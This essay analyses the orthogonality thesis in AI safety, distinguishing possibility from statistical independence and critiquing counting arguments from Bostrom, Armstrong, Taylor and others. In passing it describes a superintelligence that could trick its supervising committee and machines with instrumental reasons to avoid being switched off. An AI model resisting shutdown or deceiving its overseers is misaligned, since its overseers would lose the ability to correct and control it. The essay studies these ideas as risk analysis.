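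Cannon also suggests that some complex minds cannot have certain simple goals. Human anatomy may be incompatible with goals that suit a butterfly, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to annihilate its environment might not stay intelligent for long. The butterfly example is less damaging to Bostrom than it looks, because it concerns only one kind of complex mind. The co-possibility reading requires only one possible agent with human-level intelligence and the butterfly's goal, and that agent need not have a human brain. Cannon still calls the consequences "momentous", since his graph leaves plenty of room for a superintelligence whose goals are incompatible with ours.

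### One destination or several

The philosopher Nick Land replaces the right angle with a diagonal. Taylor developed her obliqueness thesis partly in response to him. She did not find an exact statement of his view, so she formulated it as the claim that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. The April 2026 post about selection pressure also draws on Land's idea.

"Diagonal" is a slightly misleading name for this thesis, because a diagonal line on the graph would give each level of intelligence its own goal, with no tendency for goals to become more alike. Convergence would look more like a funnel, wide among unintelligent agents and narrow among intelligent ones. A funnel is incompatible with independence, but it rules out co-possibility only if it closes completely. Taylor rejects the thesis because theories of ideal reasoning leave too much undetermined. Even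 a perfectly consistent agent needs some initial beliefs about things it cannot test and some ranking of outcomes, and consistency alone does not determine either.

There are also possibilities between every AI ending up with the same final goal and an AI being able to end up with any goal. Häggström (2021) discusses them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, in a section he credits to comments by Stuart Armstrong. He imagines an AI's final goal changing over time and asks which goals it could settle on. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle on most possible goals. If there is one true morality, and every sufficiently intelligent agent learns it and must act on it, there is only one goal it could settle on. There might also be none, if goals never stop changing, or some intermediate number.

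Häggström gives an example of how an agent's goal could change. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström expects such changes to be rare, because an agent that judges a new goal by its present one will usually find that keeping the present goal serves that goal best.

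With an intermediate number of resting places, AI designers could not choose any goal they liked. They would have to find out which resting places are good for us and start the AI in the right basin of attraction, the set of starting goals that lead to a given resting place. The number of resting places would not determine how hard this was. If there were ten, but 99% of starting goals led to the same one, almost all superintelligent agents might have the same goal. Even if there were only one resting place, other goals would still be possible, since an agent could be highly intelligent before reaching it.

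This way of thinking suits the practical problem better than the graph does, because the goals of an AI that improves itself may change over time. It also addresses a slightly different question, since Bostrom's thesis requires only that a highly intelligent agent could have a given goal, while Häggström asks whether the agent would keep it.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor mainly criticizes Arbital's strong version of the thesis, which says that "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." This means that a goal adds no difficulty to making an intelligent agent beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The strong thesis still allows that some agents would be hopeless, such as one that wanted a hash of the quantum state of the whole universe to equal zero, because nobody could work out how to bring that about.

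Taylor interprets this partly as a claim about the length of computer programs. If L is length in bits, the program for an agent with intelligence i and goal g should satisfy

L(i, g) ≈ L(i) + L(g) + constant.

As she notes, this affects how likely each pairing is. On a common way of weighting programs by simplicity, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so adding lengths amounts to multiplying weights:

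2^−L(i, g) ≈ constant × 2^−L(i) × 2^−L(g).

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side has the same form as P(i)P(g), so the strong thesis would make intelligence and goals roughly independent in an imaginary population of agents weighted this way. Taylor objects that some goals can reuse parts of the mind that pursues them. If a goal shared 30 bits with the rest of the program, the pairing would have about a billion times the weight that independence would give it. Real developers don't pick programs at random, so intelligence and goals might not be independent among the systems they build, even if the formula were exact.

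Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. Taylor therefore rejects both the strong thesis and the diagonal. Taylor also denies that agents tend to split neatly into beliefs that converge as intelligence rises and values that intelligence leaves unchanged.

Her first argument is that, because real minds are limited, some kinds of preference go more naturally with low intelligence than with high. An unintelligent agent will often have inconsistent preferences. It might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, so a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to the drink it started with. More intelligent agents tend to lose such preferences, and preferences that are inconsistent enough may limit how intelligent an agent can be.

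That establishes only a weak connection between intelligence and preferences. An agent that maximizes paperclips and one that calculates digits can both have perfectly consistent preferences, so removing inconsistency does little to favour one goal over another, and it does not favour kindness.

Taylor's argument about concepts goes further. People usually express a goal in terms of what they think exists, and more intelligent agents change their minds about what exists. A person who learns physics may wonder what has become of free will, and a paperclip may seem a less natural category to a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. The agent then has to translate its old goal into the new concepts. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to do this, and thinks any translation will distort the goal somewhat. If she is right, greater intelligence changes goals by changing the concepts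 in which agents express them.

She uses logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, to show how beliefs and values can be entangled. Many programs bet on the statements in a market, and the prices become the probabilities. Some statements are undecidable, meaning they can be neither proved nor disproved from the chosen axioms. Their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, so they resemble values, which facts alone do not fix. But it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and even their probabilities tend to become more consistent with one another as the procedure runs. Logical induction therefore has no separate part that reasoning leaves unchanged.

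This model is suggestive, but it describes beliefs about mathematics, and a builder might still find a way to give an AI a separate, stable goal. Taylor says a satisfactory way of translating goals would change her mind about the argument from concepts. One reader of her post replied that the weaker thesis still holds, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could in principle reach any coherent goal by some path. Taylor accepts that agents much like paperclip maximizers seem possible, so her case is mainly against statistical independence.

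Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, while a reader suggested 60. She admits it is unclear what question she is answering. In the statistical picture, where arrows represent variables, an angle of three degrees would mean a correlation of about 0.999, and 60 degrees would mean 0.5. But a correlation requires a population and a score for every goal, and nobody in the exchange specified either.

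### Separate parts

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post about AI design, distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that engineers could build an AI to pursue any goal, while orthogonality at runtime means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while it is running.

Runtime orthogonality is easiest to see in a system with three separate parts. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function ranks the results, and a planner searches for the best plan. To change the goal, engineers would replace the reward function and leave the rest alone. Many AI systems instead learn directly which actions earn reward, without planning each step, so a system trained on one reward may do badly if its makers switch to another. It may also not have kept the information it would need to pursue the new one.

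Engineers accept this loss of flexibility because planning everything from scratch takes a lot of computation. Full flexibility would also require storing information that is useless for the present goal but might serve another. The post therefore predicts that the degree of separation will vary between systems, depending on what their builders need and the resources they have.

None of this counts against the co-possibility reading. A company could train one system to play only chess and another to play only Go, and show that the same level of skill can serve either goal, even if the systems had no interchangeable parts. One reader of the post objected similarly that the thesis is only that intelligence and goals "need not be confounded". The post's author agreed with another reader that orthogonality in design was the core of the thesis, and said that "well factoredness" might be a better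 name for the runtime property. Another reader thought that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) have a limited form of that property, because they can pursue any goal that seems plausible given their training data, including most goals a human might have.

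## Which reading Bostrom and Armstrong argue for

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom plots intelligence against goals on a graph where each point, with a few exceptions, is a "logically possible artificial agent". A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex goals. A system might also need some processing power, and perhaps some intelligence, before a goal could guide its decisions, and until then it would be wrong to say it had the goal. An agent that can modify itself may also not keep the combination it starts with. For example, an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent.

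These exceptions all concern which agents can exist or last. To claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, Bostrom would have needed to discuss who builds the agents and how many of each kind there are, but he doesn't mention any population of agents when he states the thesis.

In a later footnote he writes that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but that it may not be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even if people knew how to build the intelligence. Goals that are hard to build in are likely to be rare. The thesis allows humane goals to be harder to give to a superintelligence than to a simple program, in which case they may be rarer among superintelligences, and intelligence would then help to predict goals. It also allows the difficulty to be the same at every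 level of intelligence, which would change only how common humane goals are overall.

### Bostrom's arguments and the word "independence"

Bostrom supports the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about what is good and not care. Bostrom adds that the thesis could still be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh any motivation its moral beliefs gave it, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring beliefs that motivate by themselves.

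Bostrom is replying to the claim that intelligence must bring certain motives with it, so he only needs to show that an exception is possible. His replies don't establish how common exceptions are. Even if Hume was right, a desire to be fair might be more common among intelligent agents, for example because the same kind of training produced both the intelligence and the desire.

Bostrom nonetheless refers soon afterwards to "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". If he meant statistical independence, this would be a mistake, because intelligence and goals can be possible in any combination without being statistically independent. The phrase makes sense if he meant that neither limits the other, since that is the whole content of the thesis.

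Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, is easier to misread. Cannon, in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), compares its version of the thesis with the earlier one. In the book, Bostrom no longer calls the constraints "weak", and he introduces the thesis as "the basic point about the independence of intelligence and motivation". He keeps the sentence about logically possible agents, but it comes a few lines before the thesis, which no longer mentions them.

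Cannon thinks that the exceptions defeat this basic point, but even on his own graph a superintelligence could have goals incompatible with ours.

### Where goals come from

When Bostrom discusses what goals to expect, he looks at the agent's origin. He thinks an intelligent alien would probably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. A member of a social species might also resent free-riders or care about its reputation. He writes that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things", and that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

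That last remark is about likelihood, at least if developers tend to do what is easy. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Arepo takes it as "actually asserting a fairly strong relationship" between intelligence and motivation. But the remark compares goals with each other, not intelligent machines with unintelligent ones. If four in five machines had simple goals, whatever their intelligence, knowing how intelligent a machine was would not help to predict its goals. It would help in a population that also included people, if the machines were the more intelligent group, because high intelligence would be a sign that the agent was a machine.

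Bostrom also denies that the thesis makes a superintelligence unpredictable, and he describes three ways to predict what one would want. The first is to look at its designers. If they can give the machine a stable goal of their choosing, anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict that goal before the machine exists. The second is to look for inherited motives. A machine that copies a particular human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after its makers had enhanced it to superintelligence. Bostrom advises caution about this second way, since the copying or the enhancement could corrupt the original values.

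Bostrom's remaining method does not require knowing the final goal. It relies on his instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A machine that makes paperclips and one that calculates pi would both usually do better if nobody switched them off, so both have a reason to protect themselves. This method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice such reasons. Intelligence could therefore help predict an agent's behavior even in a population where it was no help in predicting the agent's final goal.

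Prediction from designers and prediction from inheritance both assume that an agent's goals depend on where it comes from. This can easily connect goals with intelligence. One company might build 100 machines to cure diseases, 80 of them highly intelligent, while another builds 100 to sell advertising, 20 of them highly intelligent. A highly intelligent machine would then have an 80% chance of wanting to cure diseases, and any other machine would have a 20% chance. Intelligence and goals are therefore dependent across the whole population, even though neither company has found that intelligence leads to kindness. Once you know which company built a machine, knowing its intelligence doesn't help you predict its goal. Bostrom's paper doesn't rule out this kind of dependence, and his advice to look at the designers would help someone notice it.

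### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) is the fullest early defence of the thesis. In the abstract, he describes Bostrom's idea as the claim that the goals and intelligence of artificial agents are "independent of each other", then says he will defend a narrower version.

Armstrong opens with famous scientists and mathematicians. J. Robert Oppenheimer was politically on the left and John von Neumann on the right. Armstrong calls Darwin very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral and Newton vindictive. He lists a few who did real evil, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. He takes these cases as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect people's ethics, and asks whether intelligence and goals would also be "unrelated" in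 machines.

Armstrong's list can't be used to tell whether intelligence and values are statistically independent. Everyone on it was highly intelligent, so there is no comparison group, and Armstrong picked them because they differed. One could draw up an equally varied list from a population in which 90% of intelligent people were kind and only 10% of everyone else was. The list does show that brilliant people can have very different values, which is what matters for the co-possibility reading.

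Armstrong then narrows the claim. He writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent might want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. He excludes these goals, along with any that are too complex to use, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. He also sets aside whether intelligence and goals can "vary freely" over time, and treats the thesis as a claim about "possible states". Since one can always make an agent less intelligent, he thinks the interesting part is whether highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

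### What his arguments establish

Armstrong begins with agents that need only exist in theory. AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent that earns as much reward as possible, so it can serve any goal whose achievement can be measured and rewarded. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent that powerful to design a practical AI with the same goal. If it could succeed, the practical AI could exist in our world. Armstrong says that anyone who denies that such an AI is possible for some goal must also hold that a whole society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an efficient agent that pursued that goal.

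In the 2012 draft, Armstrong claimed that AIXI could maximize any utility function, a rule that scores each outcome. A reader objected that AIXI can only maximize the signal it receives, not some state of the outside world, and in the final paper Armstrong refers to reward signals instead. The objection is serious because an agent that makes paperclips only to earn a reward has the reward as its final goal. But it is about whether a certain agent is possible, so the reader took possibility to be the issue.

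Armstrong asks which goals people could build into AIs of human ability. The answer is easy for designs with a separate, replaceable utility function, but many designs have none, so he turns to the goals people already have. These vary widely, since humanity has included saints, serial killers, firefighters and people who enjoyed public executions. He argues that a machine could have any goal that a person has ever had, most obviously if the machine were a digital copy of that person's brain.

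A reader of the draft complained that some of these are poor examples of final goals, since some serial killers would rather be free of their compulsion. Someone replied that it was "an existence argument", so a few bad examples didn't matter. That reply is fair, but it wouldn't work for a claim about how often such goals occur.

Armstrong describes several ways to create agents with goals beyond human ones. Engineers might take a charity worker's devotion to saving lives and redirect it towards making paperclips. They could build a machine in which one part threatens to erase the rest unless it pursues a given goal, much as a person threatened with a gun will do almost anything. They could introduce random errors, create an agent whose only goal is to frustrate another agent, or combine two agents into one with a joint goal.

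In some of these cases, the intelligent part of the machine has survival as its goal and makes paperclips only as a means to it. Armstrong can still count the whole machine as having the goal of making paperclips because, in his informal definition, a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. Someone with a stricter definition of a final goal would accept fewer of his examples.

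Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because the process that creates such a machine might not be able to produce every goal. He considers two views that oppose the thesis. Incompleteness is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have a goal from certain large categories. Convergence, in his sense, is the claim that "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals", where small means smaller than the present range of human motives. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but he says that people are often really arguing about convergence.

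His main reply is that designers would resist convergence. A designer who wants some goal achieved has a reason to stop the machine's goals from changing, so convergence requires every such attempt to fail, even when the designer sees the problem coming. He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the Oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the best one. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with that goal. A committee of human-level AIs might similarly supervise a superintelligence, though he admits that this fails if the superintelligence can trick or seduce them all.

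His oddest proposal is to promise a kind superintelligence a large reward for pursuing some other goal for a day, switch it off before it receives the reward, and start again the next morning with a fresh copy.

Even if these arguments are all sound, they don't show how often any goal will occur. Suppose that 99% of superintelligences wanted to help people and the rest had every other sort of goal. Convergence in Armstrong's sense would be false, yet anyone who met a superintelligence could be fairly confident that it wanted to help. When Armstrong calls convergence "very unlikely", he means that the theory is unlikely to be true, not that few machines would share a goal.

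His argument about designers even gives a reason to expect some goals to be much more common than others. If nearly all designers wanted kind machines and knew how to make them, nearly all machines would be kind, though a designer who wanted paperclips could still build a machine with that goal. He notes in a footnote that a niche goal would become common if people copied an AI with that goal millions of times. How common a goal is depends on choices like these, which his arguments leave open.

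Armstrong recognizes much of this when he discusses practical design. He writes that a particular team will build the first AIs by particular methods, and that its training will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For such a team, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

The 2012 draft, posted on the forum LessWrong as *General purpose intelligence*, was less clear about this. It included a section on a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which concerns what to believe given present knowledge. Armstrong predicted that the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because people would know enough about the designs to expect particular goals. But he also wrote that it would still be possible in theory to build an AI with any goal. Since that possibility would remain, the claim he expected to collapse was about which goals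 to expect.

One reader pointed out that a Bayesian should talk about probabilities rather than possibilities, and that it would be "clearly wrong" to treat all goals as equally likely. Another thought that in practice intelligence and goals would be "highly correlated in some complex fashion". Armstrong replied to the first objection that he would restructure the section, but the final paper does not include it.

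### "Extremely little constraint"

For machines that people could build, Armstrong aims to show only that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have", a weaker claim than even the narrower thesis. Arepo thinks Armstrong meant that very few pairings are impossible, but that the more natural reading is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any set of motives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was unfair, and that anyone who reads the sentence that way doesn't know what "constraint" means.

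Byrnes is right about the ordinary meaning. American law lets parents give a child almost any name, but that doesn't mean all names are equally common, or that a person's name is no clue to their age. Arepo's paraphrase is also stronger than independence, which doesn't require all goals to be equally common.

Armstrong must have meant a claim about possibility, not statistical independence. The best argument for this is that he calls the claim "a still weaker thesis" than the one about which agents can exist, whereas independence would be a stronger claim, at least if every goal had some chance of occurring. His words "could have" also suggest possibility. The statistical reading isn't absurd, though. Scientists often say that evidence constrains a quantity when it only makes some values less likely, and Armstrong's sentence is about what "the fact of being of high intelligence" provides,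 which sounds a little like evidence.

Arepo replied to Byrnes that if the way readers understand the word affects their decisions, it hardly matters whether they have misunderstood it. This is a partly fair complaint about the paper as a whole. Armstrong uses "independent" in the abstract and "unrelated" in the introduction, and he concludes that "there are no shortcuts" to knowing an agent's final goals. But his arguments don't rule out a population like the one in Table A, where 90% of intelligent agents are benign and intelligence would therefore be a very useful shortcut. His arguments do support his milder conclusion that we cannot rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent, since a 10% chance of disaster would be far too high.

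Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments therefore support the co-possibility reading, though Armstrong's is somewhat more open to dispute for machines that people could build. The arguments give almost no support to the independence reading. Bostrom and Armstrong don't measure or estimate how goals are distributed at different levels of intelligence, and the parts about designers and inheritance suggest that intelligence and goals will often not be independent.

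### How later summaries merge the readings

*Mammalian Value Systems* calls intelligence and goals "independent variables", a phrase it quotes from Bostrom's 2014 book, so Bostrom is responsible for the phrase's ambiguity. In an experiment, an independent variable is one that the researcher sets, and a researcher who sets two of them can usually choose any combination of values. That sense fits what Bostrom means, but a reader who thinks of statistics will probably take the phrase to mean that the variables are unrelated.

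Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, who wrote the paper, also say in their own words that an agent's cognitive capacities "are independent of the goal structure", but add that this is "not a free orthogonality". An AI that sorts family photographs needs algorithms from computer vision, not computer algebra, so its goal affects which abilities it must have. They therefore use "independent" loosely, and by the end of the discussion it means only that one should not assume a particular goal when reasoning about intelligence in the abstract.

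*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, is more careful. It explains "orthogonal" as meaning that any combination is possible, and correctly infers that intelligence does not "inherently dictate" an agent's goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map of Bostrom's book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, instead states the thesis as saying that cognitive abilities are "largely independent from" final goals and "do not determine" them. If "independent" has its statistical sense, the first phrase is a much stronger claim than the second. In the map, the thesis is one of the premises for the conclusion that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, so a reader could easily think Bostrom had shown more about likelihood than he did.

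Critics can also confuse the two readings. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects an "absolute separation" that it traces to classical decision theory, which uses one set of variables for what an agent knows and another for what it values. But decision theorists can use separate variables for knowledge and values without assuming that the two are unrelated among real agents, just as a doctor can record height and weight in separate columns even though taller people tend to weigh more.

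*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) avoids the confusion. It presents the thesis as a claim about which minds can exist, and finds no reason to think a paperclip maximizer is impossible. It then points out that we shouldn't expect to build something just because we can, and bases its case that AI will be dangerous on a separate argument about how training selects goals.

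## How defenders move from possible goals to likely goals

If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, it is tempting to conclude that it would almost certainly have a bad one. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Any final goal can go with high intelligence.
2. Few possible goals are compatible with human survival.
3. Building a superintelligence amounts to an even draw from all possible goals, in which each goal has the same chance.
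4. So a superintelligence is almost certainly dangerous.

This is a counting argument. It treats a kind of goal as unlikely because that kind makes up a small part of all possible goals. The argument starts from the co-possibility reading. Defenders often support the premise about survival with instrumental convergence, since a machine with almost any goal could use resources that people need to live. These steps show only that a superintelligence could be dangerous in a great many ways. The "almost certainly" in the conclusion depends on the even draw.

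Neither reading of the thesis implies that every goal is equally likely. The co-possibility reading assigns no probabilities to goals, and the independence reading is compatible with any base rates for them. A comment on Arepo's forum post borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. People could in principle give cars any goals, but this has almost no bearing on which goals cars will have.

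### A million goals

Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible goals, and people would survive a superintelligence only if it had one of a particular 1,000. If every goal is equally likely, the chance that it has one of those is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that developers aim for a compatible goal and get one nine times in ten. Each time they fail, the result is an even draw from the whole million. The chance of a compatible goal is then

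0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001,

or 90.01%.

If the odds in each case are the same at every level of intelligence, both cases satisfy both readings. Every pairing is possible because every goal has some chance at every level, and knowing how intelligent a machine is doesn't help you predict its goal. But the chance of a dangerous goal is 99.9% in one case and 9.99% in the other, so independence alone doesn't make misalignment (an AI having goals that conflict with ours) likely.

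Defenders often stress how enormous the space of goals is. Its size matters a great deal if every goal is equally likely, but hardly at all if developers usually succeed in giving a system the goal they intend. In the table, the number of compatible goals stays at 1,000.

| Chance of a compatible goal | 1 million possible goals | 1 trillion possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
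| Developers succeed nine times in ten | 90.01% | 90.00000001% |

The count does affect the chance that developers who fail to instil the goal they intended will get a safe one by luck. That chance is tiny in both columns, and even this calculation assumes that a failure is equally likely to produce any possible goal. Developers who aim for kindness and miss may be more likely to get a distorted version of kindness than a desire to make paperclips, and it is not obvious which would be worse.

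A 9.99% chance of extinction would be a terrible risk, so someone can reject the counting argument and still be very worried. The odds could also get worse as machines improve. If developers gave good goals to nine in ten weak machines but only one in ten superintelligent ones, high intelligence would be a sign of bad goals. Pessimists don't need intelligence and goals to be statistically independent, and some of their arguments imply that they aren't.

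### Even over what?

Giving every goal an equal chance of being drawn requires a list of goals, and there are many ways to make one. If the list is infinite, the chances can't be equal, because equal chances above zero would add up to more than 100% and chances of zero would add up to zero. If the list is finite, the chance of drawing a particular kind of goal depends on what counts as one goal.

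*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post of May 2026, illustrates this with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. In the puzzle, you draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle. You then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If you pick its two endpoints at random, the chance is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is 1/2. If you pick a random point inside the circle and use it as the chord's midpoint, the chance is 1/4. Each method chooses evenly from a different set of possibilities, and all three fit the question as worded.

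The million goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose that 2,000 of them concern human welfare, including all 1,000 compatible ones, and that the other 998,000 fall under nine other subjects, such as stationery and mathematics. If we choose one of the ten subjects with equal probability, then choose a goal within it with equal probability, the chance of a compatible goal is 1/10 × 1/2, or 5%. That is 50 times the original 0.1%, even though we have no new information about AI. If we sort the goals only into "compatible" and "incompatible" and give each category equal probability, the chance is 50%.

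Some people weight goals by simplicity instead. Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, complains that such discussions are often vague about what simplicity means. He reports that Evan Hubinger, who works in the same field, measures it by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in the formula Taylor discussed, a goal that takes 100 more bits to write down has about 10³⁰ times less weight. If compatible goals are complicated, their probability could then be far below 0.1%. But an AI that has learned from human writing may already have a concept of kindness, and pointing to that concept might take very little code.

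A reader of the May 2026 post replied that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any weighting, unless a lot of very specific information was built into it. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and argued by analogy that very few of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Many intelligent animals have legs anyway, because evolution did not pick evenly from the possible sets.

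The reader's reply is somewhat persuasive, because it is hard to think of a natural list on which most goals are good for humans. But training an AI consists largely of putting very specific information into it. The reader seemed to accept this. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, then guessed that training on ordinary data might raise it to about 20% and further training to about 50%. He said these were the first numbers that came to mind, but they show how much training may change an estimate based on counting alone. The post's author allowed that counting provides some evidence, though less of it the further the count is from how people really train AI.

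### Whether people argue this way

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), Arepo criticizes AI safety advocates for sliding from one reading to the other. Arepo calls this a "motte and bailey", which means asserting a bold claim but retreating to a more modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is the co-possibility reading, and Arepo identifies two bolder ones. The first is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, which Arepo considers plausible but in need of its own evidence. The second is that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely.

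This last claim combines two ideas, and the 90.01% case shows that one can be true without the other. Arepo connects them with a parenthetical remark that a superintelligence with motives drawn at random from all possible motives would be very unlikely to suit humans. This random sampling is the even draw, which deserved more attention than Arepo gave it.

Arepo also confuses a correlation with a base rate. The essay's main reason to expect a correlation between intelligence and motives is that nearly all developers may want human-friendly AI and may find it about as easy to build as any other kind. If that held at every level of intelligence, nearly all AIs would be friendly, but knowing an AI's intelligence still wouldn't help you predict whether it was one of the friendly ones.

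Arepo polled people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good, on how they understood the thesis. In one poll, 14 of 16 people said it implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility. But an early comment on that poll called "no statistical relationship" clearly false, which may have put others off choosing it. The polls were small and their results conflicted, so they mainly show that the wording matters. Arepo guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to mean independence.

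The essay also quotes three prominent sources as examples of this interpretation. David Denkenberger and colleagues call a superintelligence's goals "essentially arbitrary", citing Bostrom, in a paper that compares spending on AI safety with spending on food for global catastrophes. "Arbitrary" could mean that nothing limits the choice of goals, which is close to what Bostrom argued, or that the goals are random, which he did not argue.

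The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* is more definite. MacAskill writes of the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's 2014 book, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." This is a claim about likelihood, but a machine could have different aims from ours without killing us. Arepo could not remember whether the claim was Bostrom's own or MacAskill's interpretation of him.

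Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, comes closest to the even draw. Unless we have a specific reason to expect a sample from a tiny part of an enormous space, he asks, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" That is a fair question for someone who thinks good goals will come about by themselves. But most developers are trying to give AI good goals, and people disagree about whether their efforts are good enough to count as a specific reason.

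All these passages support Arepo's complaint that people draw conclusions about likelihood from the thesis. But they are weak evidence that anyone believes in statistical independence, because they are about how likely good goals are, not whether intelligence predicts them. Two comments under the essay are better evidence. One reader had thought until then that the orthogonality thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned about AI. Another had never thought about the difference between no known law connecting intelligence with motives and almost no correlation between them, but had taken the word "orthogonality" to suggest the latter.

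### What "by default" means

Steven Byrnes, who had objected to Arepo's reading of Armstrong, called the orthogonality thesis "one little ingredient" of the case for working on AI safety. He agreed that it would be wrong to infer from the thesis alone that alignment is hard, but doubted that many people did. He said that well-known writers add other ingredients, such as arms races between developers and the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

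Another commenter gave Yudkowsky as a counterexample. In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan asked people who worry about one particular disaster why they find it so much more compelling than all the others. Yudkowsky (2016) responded by asking which of four statements Caplan denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis, from which Yudkowsky inferred that AIs are "not automatically nice". The second was instrumental convergence. The third was that AIs could improve very quickly or end up far more capable than us, and the fourth was that unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

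Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he called this "a flimsy reason to worry", since humanity isn't automatically nice either. He thought the conclusion required the premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this premise plausible, but only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and he was no more afraid of those AIs than of un-nice governments. He also rejected the statement about rapid improvement.

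Caplan was right that the orthogonality thesis did not establish how likely dangerous AIs are. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that "only probabilities matter", though he was talking about the speed of progress. He then asked whether Caplan thought AIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximizer were improbable unless governments made them deliberately. That was the right question, but Caplan did not answer it. Another reader argued that since Caplan accepted instrumental convergence, he should expect dangerous AIs to be easy to make by accident. Instrumental convergence does make accidents more dangerous, because so many goals would lead a machine to harm us, but it doesn't determine how often developers will have such accidents.

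Yudkowsky's last statement also said that AI with general abilities "by default does things we regard as harmful", but people interpret "by default" differently. One commenter on Arepo's essay took it to mean that a random AI is probably not aligned. Another used it to mean what will happen if AI development carries on as usual, with no concerted effort to prevent a catastrophe. Arepo called it a "murky term". The first reading again treats all possible goals as equally likely, while the second is a claim about what developers do and how well it works.

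After the four statements, Yudkowsky discusses developers, as someone pointed out to the commenter who had quoted only those statements. He compares aligning a superintelligence to launching a rocket, where extreme stresses make ordinary engineering habits inadequate. He also compares it to sending a probe to Neptune, which nobody can repair if its system for receiving corrections breaks, and to cryptography, because once something goes wrong, an intelligent opponent may be searching for flaws in the safety measures. He adds that people trying to build such an AI take less care than engineers building an ordinary bridge.

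If these comparisons are good, developers will probably fail, and Yudkowsky doesn't need to assume that all goals are equally likely. But the comparisons don't give a numerical probability of failure. He conceded that a good outcome "wouldn't be extremely surprising", although he would have to learn something new before he expected one.

The comparison with rockets also counts against independence. Yudkowsky argues that methods that work on weaker systems will fail under the stress of superhuman intelligence. If stronger systems therefore end up with bad goals more often, intelligence helps to predict goals. But he might mean only that the same bad goal does more damage in a more capable system, which would be compatible with independence.

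### All possible programs

Byrnes told Arepo that he accepted something like the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent across "the space of all possible intelligent algorithms". Although he was pessimistic about how things would turn out, he thought it much less likely that an AI built by human programmers would have a goal chosen uniformly at random, because he hoped programmers do not sample uniformly from all possible algorithms.

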